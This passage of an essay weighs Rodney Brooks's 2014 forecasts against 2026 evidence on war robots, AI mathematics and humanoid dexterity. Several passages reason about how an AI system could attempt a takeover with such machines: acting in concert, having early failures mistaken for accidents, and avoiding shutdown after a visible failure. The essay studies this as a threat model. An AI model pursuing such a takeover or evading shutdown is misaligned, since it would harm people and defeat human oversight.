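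Many robots don't come back. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier who was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a journey of 64 kilometres. As in the attack by fifty machines, one success was enough despite the losses, though here it saved a life. In late 2025 the head of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. Armour would save some of them but make them heavier, hotter and more expensive. Ukraine has mostly preferred light robots that it can replace quickly.

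Few of these robots fight. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of their tasks involve carrying supplies or evacuating casualties, and 2% are combat. But Tencore said the number of combat missions was growing every month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a robot that held a fighting position for more than a month and shielded Ukrainian infantry from repeated attacks. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a machine gun to a Russian-held spit, where the robot drove ashore and opened fire. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* reported in November that Ukraine had sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions, though the claim comes from the Russian side.

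### The people behind the machines

A roboticist could fairly reply that these machines are closer to remote-controlled vehicles than to independent robots. After Ukrainian robots captured a Russian position in the spring of 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) noted that ground robots still mostly depend on an operator and a constant control link. The enemy can jam a radio link, and hills or bad weather can interrupt it. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range, and an explosion can cut it. Because the robots need operators, they don't greatly reduce the number of soldiers an army needs, although an operator survives when the robot is destroyed.

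The robots depend even more on people when they have to travel far. Bidochko reports that supply routes now run through 15 to 20 kilometres of dangerous ground, while many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres. The robots rarely travel faster than 15 kilometres an hour, so a mission can require hours of uninterrupted control. If the video fails, the robot may get stuck in a crater. Other people train the operators, adapt the robots to local ground and repair them near the front. The enemy can also attack these people, and CSIS notes that the Russian drone unit Rubikon has been effective at hitting Ukrainian drone operators and cutting supply lines.

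Autonomy had reduced this dependence only a little by 2026. The head of Ark Robotics estimated that at most 1% of the systems used in combat were truly autonomous. Most systems sold as autonomous follow a planned route or steer around simple obstacles, and a person still makes the important decisions. Each extra drone generally needs another operator. Developers are working on navigation without GPS, robots that can carry on or return after losing contact, and software that lets one person supervise several machines.

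AI has automated the last part of a drone attack, when the drone hits somebody, more than the earlier parts. The Hornet, a one-way attack drone made by Ukrainian and American companies, costs roughly $6,000 and can fly up to 150 kilometres. It uses AI to find targets in its video, tell decoys from real equipment and guide itself during the final phase of the flight. The AI runs on the drone, so jamming the satellite link doesn't stop it. People still have to build the drones, take them to the front, decide where to send them and launch them.

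The roboticists are right that these weapons can't work without human operators and mechanics, but the weapons are still dangerous to the soldiers they attack. An AI system that tried to take over with them would depend on the same people.

A failed attack would also set an AI system back more than it sets back an army. Ukraine can lose 45 of 50 drones and send another 50 the next night, because everyone already knows it is at war with Russia. An AI system that tried to seize control and visibly failed would give people a reason to shut it down, so it might not get a second attempt. Large numbers of unreliable machines would help it only if they all acted at about the same time, or if people mistook the early failures for accidents.

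### How long a fleet lasts without repairs

Fragility puts a much firmer limit on what machines can do without people for a long time. Take the robot that runs for an average of 24 hours between failures, and assume that it is equally likely to fail in any hour. The chance that it is still working after *t* hours is:

*e^(−t/24)*

Of 1,000 such robots with nobody to repair them, about 370 would still be working after a day and about one after a week. Real failures are less regular than this, but no plausible correction to the estimate would have the fleet still working after a year.

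An attack doesn't have to last that long. By the same formula, a drone that breaks down once a day on average has a 98% chance of completing a half-hour flight.

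## How the forecasts stand in December 2026

A cheap drone can kill with parts that engineers already have, whereas Brooks's 2014 forecast was about abilities that machines lacked and that he thought people would need "most likely, centuries" to invent. Twelve years is too short to confirm such a forecast, but if machines have already gained some of those abilities, that would count against it.

### "No one knows, they just guess"

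Brooks backed up his post with a study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI. He cited its findings that experts had done no better than anyone else and that forecasters had tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date. They reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

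The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, in which one of the labels was "expert authority". Several people, including Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and noted that Grace had caught the error because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available.

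The forecasts vary as widely as Brooks thought in 2014. When Armstrong sorted them again by occupation, 27% of those from AI researchers gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and 23% gave one more than 75 years ahead. For researchers working specifically on AGI, the shares were 54% and 8%, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The samples are small, but they suggest that Brooks was not unusual among AI researchers in expecting a long wait.

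Sotala had made a different objection at the time, one that the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. In a blog comment that MIRI quoted, he found it "slightly curious" that Brooks said nobody knew when human-level AI would come and then, in the next paragraph, confidently put it too far off to worry about. Sotala thought his own study supported uncertainty in both directions. MIRI added that an educated person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that anyone would build a working aeroplane within 60 years, but no good reason to say that it would take centuries. MIRI granted that AI researchers might be more like someone in 1750 trying to foresee the Wright brothers.

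Brooks could reply that past forecasts were mostly too early, so it is sensible to add some years. Those failures are a reason to distrust short forecasts, but they don't help anyone choose between 50 years and 500, because only forecasts of an early arrival have had time to fail. If somebody predicted in 1960 that AI would take 300 years, nobody could call that forecast too early until 2260.

A better defence is that Brooks was relying on his sense of how hard the missing discoveries would be. But Armstrong and Sotala thought the timing of discoveries was the hardest to predict. They argued that people can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of routine work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a sign that nobody was close to solving it, but it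 was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell objected to "centuries" with a story about how quickly ideas can arrive. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split atom split others. Russell wrote that a discovery may sometimes come within hours of an expert's dismissal.

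Szilard's case shows that a leading expert's confident dismissal doesn't guarantee a long wait. But we can't tell from it how often such surprises happen, because people retell this story and forget the experts who called something impossible and were right.

The details also support Brooks a little, because Szilard's idea took more than a decade of engineering to realize, and engineering is what Brooks knows best. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, which was to fire protons at lithium, because so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it released. Szilard was thinking of a different method, which was still only an idea he had while crossing the road. He demonstrated fission in uranium in March 1939, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, nearly twelve years after he had the idea.

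Russell wrote that the story didn't prove AI would be the end of the world, and that a convincing argument for a small but real possibility was enough.

### Machine reasoning after twelve years

AI systems now do original mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem they have helped to solve. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

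AI systems can also work on one job for much longer than they used to. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that dozens of agents under one researcher had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the main idea. Both predictions came true with large language models (LLMs), whose key paper had appeared in June 2017, but Brooks wrote in January 2026 that he'd had "no idea it would be LLMs".

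In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks made a more important admission, that language models had become good at language and at answering general questions without any experience of the world beyond text. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need such experience, and he called the change "head spinning for most researchers, including me". In 2014 he had presented the symbol grounding problem as one of the main obstacles to a machine that understands the world. If a machine can get this far without solving that problem, the forecast of "centuries" loses much of its support.

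He still thinks people overrate these systems. In January he wrote that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer and may or may not be accurate. When he asked ChatGPT for help with a compiler, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist, then apologised when he asked for the documentation. He predicted that progress over the next decade would come from surrounding the models with mechanisms that control them, and he praised the newer coding assistants as an example. Lean is a very strict mechanism of this kind, because it rejects proofs that merely sound right. The mathematical results therefore fit his prediction rather well, but they also overcome his objection in the one field where a computer can check everything.

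His warning about mistaking performance for competence remains useful too. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A person who could prove the local smoothing conjecture would probably judge research better than these models do.

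Brooks can also point out that nobody has fully met his conditions. A language model's understanding of the world is not "direct" if that means learning from its own senses and actions. His longer-range predictions about minds are also still open, including an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. But he had expected the innovations behind each condition to take thousands of scientists and engineers centuries, and machines gained a large part of what he meant by understanding in about a decade. The 2014 post was wrong about when machines would reason well enough to matter.

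### Why Brooks thinks robots won't learn dexterity

Brooks's argument about hands has held up much better. In the September 2025 essay, he noted that Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled hand stacking blocks at MIT in 1961. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart and dates from the mid-1960s. One German company sells more than a thousand varieties of it. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

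Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to get past this with machine learning. Training on huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, so the companies plan to record people using their hands and train robots on the recordings. In 2025 Tesla was sending out workers with five cameras mounted on helmets and backpacks to film themselves folding T-shirts and picking things up.

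Brooks thinks this misreads the earlier successes, because engineers had first put each kind of data into a form that suited the learning system. Speech recognition starts by cutting sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separating the frequencies, using methods from telephone engineering. Image labelling uses a network design that a Japanese researcher based on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into about 50,000 common pieces and give each piece a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, so that similar pieces are close together. In all three cases, people already knew how to record the signal, send it elsewhere and play it back to another person, which nobody can do with touch.

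Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also have sensors. Cameras record none of these signals, so he concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data.

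Brooks also thinks robots are being taught the wrong thing. They usually learn a policy, a rule that goes straight from what their sensors detect now to what they should do now. People seem to follow a plan, such as finding a match, turning it round and striking it, and use touch to adjust each stage. A robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he was confident both points would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a further argument, that learning may not be the right approach at all.

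A reader raised the best objection in the comments. Sceptics once argued that machines could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machine has never seen or felt. That argument was also about missing data, and it was wrong, so maybe enough video will make up for the lack of touch. The reader partly answered the objection by noting that the internet supplied the text for language models, while no comparable source of data exists for hands.

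The film of the match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did eventually light it. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works in an office, that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that companies are promising robots that can do every manual job. His reply is a fair answer to the companies, but the plastic grabber he described to Ford in 2018 has no sensors in its claw, and a person holding one can still outdo any robot. The person feels some force through the handle, which suggests that a robot might be able to do a lot with a cruder sense of touch than ours.

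Brooks does not think the problem is unsolvable. He praised a group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. He expected such work to take years to produce solid demonstrations, and more years to produce anything a customer would buy.

### Why a larger robot is more dangerous when it falls

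The same essay says that people walk with springy muscles and tendons, which store energy from one step and return it in the next. Humanoids are stiff, and they keep their balance by using powerful motors to pump in energy whenever they start to tip. The robot loses this extra energy over the next few steps if it stays up, but if the balancing fails, its metal legs are suddenly free to swing and can hit hard.

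Small humanoids seem safe to stand beside, but Brooks warns that larger ones are a different matter. If an engineer multiplies every length by *s*, the volume and therefore the mass grow by *s³*:

*1.5³ ≈ 3.4 and 2³ = 8*

A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to make the same movements. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only with the square of the robot's height, so the larger robot also needs proportionally thicker legs, which add more weight. Brooks could have made the point more strongly, because the energy of a fall depends on height as well as mass. It therefore grows with the fourth power of height, or 16 times for a robot twice as tall. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot that is walking.

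Even an emergency stop button is a problem for a balancing robot. On factory robots the button cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot without power may fall on whoever pressed it. A commenter who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, answered that companies can keep people and robots apart for now. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work among people in industry. Brooks was unconvinced and replied that "all future timelines are conservative until they are not."

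Safety rules slow companies that want to sell humanoids for care homes, but they would not restrain a hostile machine. So this part of his argument is good evidence about how soon humanoids will be common, but it is irrelevant to whether they could hurt people.

### Brooks's dated predictions

In January 2026 Brooks listed a dozen things a person would have to accept to believe the heads of humanoid robot companies. Several were faults in the robots, which had done no practical work, grasped things painfully slowly and could not get up after a fall. Their batteries lasted minutes, and they couldn't recharge themselves. Companies showed films of robots acting on their own, but at live demonstrations a person controlled the hands, and every plan for putting robots in homes included a remote operator. One chief executive expected humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or roughly 13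 million robots.

He formally predicted that, over the decade to 2036, the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He allowed that it might still improve markedly, and reported that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles. Such grippers let warehouse robots pick up parcels without anything resembling a human hand.

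In his mid-2026 review, Brooks marked two of his 2018 predictions as correct, about eighteen months before their deadline. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no robot in regular use would carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He complained of "humanoid theater", in which the homes are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people in them. He is well placed to notice the difference, as a founder of a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes. But he is not a neutral observer, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over the work.

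Many of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. Such a prediction is wrong only if the thing happens before that date, so it can't be wrong if the thing never happens. Brooks now says he was far too optimistic about robots for the elderly, but he still scores that prediction as correct. His record is therefore good evidence that he is hard to fool with a demonstration, but weaker evidence that he can tell when something will happen.

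In 2014, Rodney Brooks said that dexterous hands or other tools that could "out manipulate people" would probably take centuries. In his 2018 list, he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, adding "I hope!" He has kept those dates. A generally available hand need not be better than a human one, but his expected wait fell from centuries to about two decades.

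### What humanoids did in 2026

Some of the January complaints were out of date by December. The most useful example in Neely (2026), *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, is a test that the Chinese company AGIBOT ran in a Shanghai convenience store in November. Six humanoids started a 24-hour shift and four finished it. Together they handled 1,730 tasks, or one every three to five minutes for each robot. One of the other two could not get round a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop. The other could not stock the shelves.

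In Neely's account, those two robots failed because they met something they did not know how to deal with, not because they broke down. Brooks described this kind of failure in 2014. The test is more informative than a polished film because the company's failures became public along with its successes. However, a count of tasks does not show whether anyone was helping the robots remotely, so it does not prove that they worked unattended for a day.

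The same week, Xiaomi had two humanoids sort parts for a full eight-hour factory shift, with no reported malfunctions. The company would not say how many parts they sorted. Even as a test of endurance this is weak, as some arithmetic shows. For two robots like the field robots of 2004, which averaged 24 hours between failures, the chance of getting through eight hours each is:

*e^(−16/24) ≈ 0.51*

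So robots no more reliable than those of 2004 would pass Xiaomi's test about half the time. By the same reasoning, at least four out of six such robots would finish a 24-hour shift about one time in seven. The Shanghai result is therefore a better sign of progress, but a company would need weeks of such shifts to establish a failure rate. A good comparison is a Sawyer, a one-armed robot that Brooks's company, Rethink, had sold to a factory in Oregon. The robot, which did not have to walk, had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, when it stopped work in late 2025.

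The best evidence from homes comes from Figure, one of the companies Brooks had criticised for relying on video. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September Figure published results from 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

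If each task took 30 steps and any mistake ruined it, the data on human behaviour would have cut mistakes from one step in 13 to about one in 50. That is still far from the one in 600 needed to finish 95% of the tasks. The number of steps is a guess, but the pattern would hold for any long task.

This is the most direct test so far of Brooks's claim that companies are collecting the wrong data, and the results partly contradict his claim. Recordings of people made a very large difference in real homes, but the tasks were well suited to learning from recordings. In 2025 Brooks quoted his colleague Benjie Holson, who explained that folding a towel needs no sense of touch, little force and a precision of only one to three centimetres. A robot can pinch a corner, pull and look at the result. Holson's list of harder challenges includes hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning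 peanut butter off its own hand. Brooks added finding the right object in a bag by feel. Success at tasks like these, in places the robot has not seen before, would be strong evidence that Brooks is wrong.

| Brooks's complaint, January 2026 | Evidence from later in the year |
|---|---|
| No practical work | 1,730 tasks in a shop; an eight-hour shift sorting parts |
| Batteries last minutes | Shifts of eight and 24 hours, though changing batteries or recharging could explain these |
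| People control the hands at live demonstrations | Figure's comparison of two trained models in 30 homes |
| No skilled use of several fingers | Towels, beds and sorted parts, which need little of it |

Companies are making more humanoids. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the total for the first nine months above 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, where robots can be useful as attractions. Putting humanoids in 10% of American homes would take more than 300 times that nine-month total. Factories, meanwhile, have about five million robots of all kinds, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

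Industrial customers are more careful. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The title of Carscoops' August article about car factories, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), reasonably summarizes the state of the field. In November, Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, had named embodied AI (AI that acts through a body) one of the most inspiring open challenges.

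### Clever machines with clumsy hands

In 2014 Brooks expected machines to take centuries to understand the world, to understand people and to gain physical skill. He therefore had no need to ask what would happen if some of these abilities came much earlier than the rest, as they now have. Machines prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while a full rubbish bin can stop a robot from working for the rest of the day.

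Moravec, who described reasoning as the easy part in the 1980s, would not have been surprised that it came first. That order fits less well with Winfield's view that a mind needs a good body, and with the practice of using robots to gauge AI in general. The practice was sensible in 2014, when no other machine understood much more than a robot that couldn't tell a person from a chair. Today, a robot's behaviour is a poor guide to what a language model can do.

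The change also means that most of the reassurance in Brooks's timetable now depends on a takeover needing dexterous hands, which was always the easiest condition to doubt. Whether it was true hardly mattered while machine understanding seemed centuries away too.

Clever software may also shorten the wait for good robot hands, though how much depends on whether Brooks is right about touch. If robots lack data that nobody can yet record, people have to invent sensors, build them into hands and collect the recordings in real time, and even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for the experiments. If video and better training are enough, progress could come suddenly, through a software update. Figure's results support this second possibility for towels and beds, but don't settle the question for matches and shirt buttons.

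Until somebody builds dexterous robot hands, AI systems will need people for most skilled physical work. If robot hands are still pathetic in 2036, as Brooks predicts, and good ones are generally available by 2040, as he hopes, people will keep this advantage for another ten to fourteen years.
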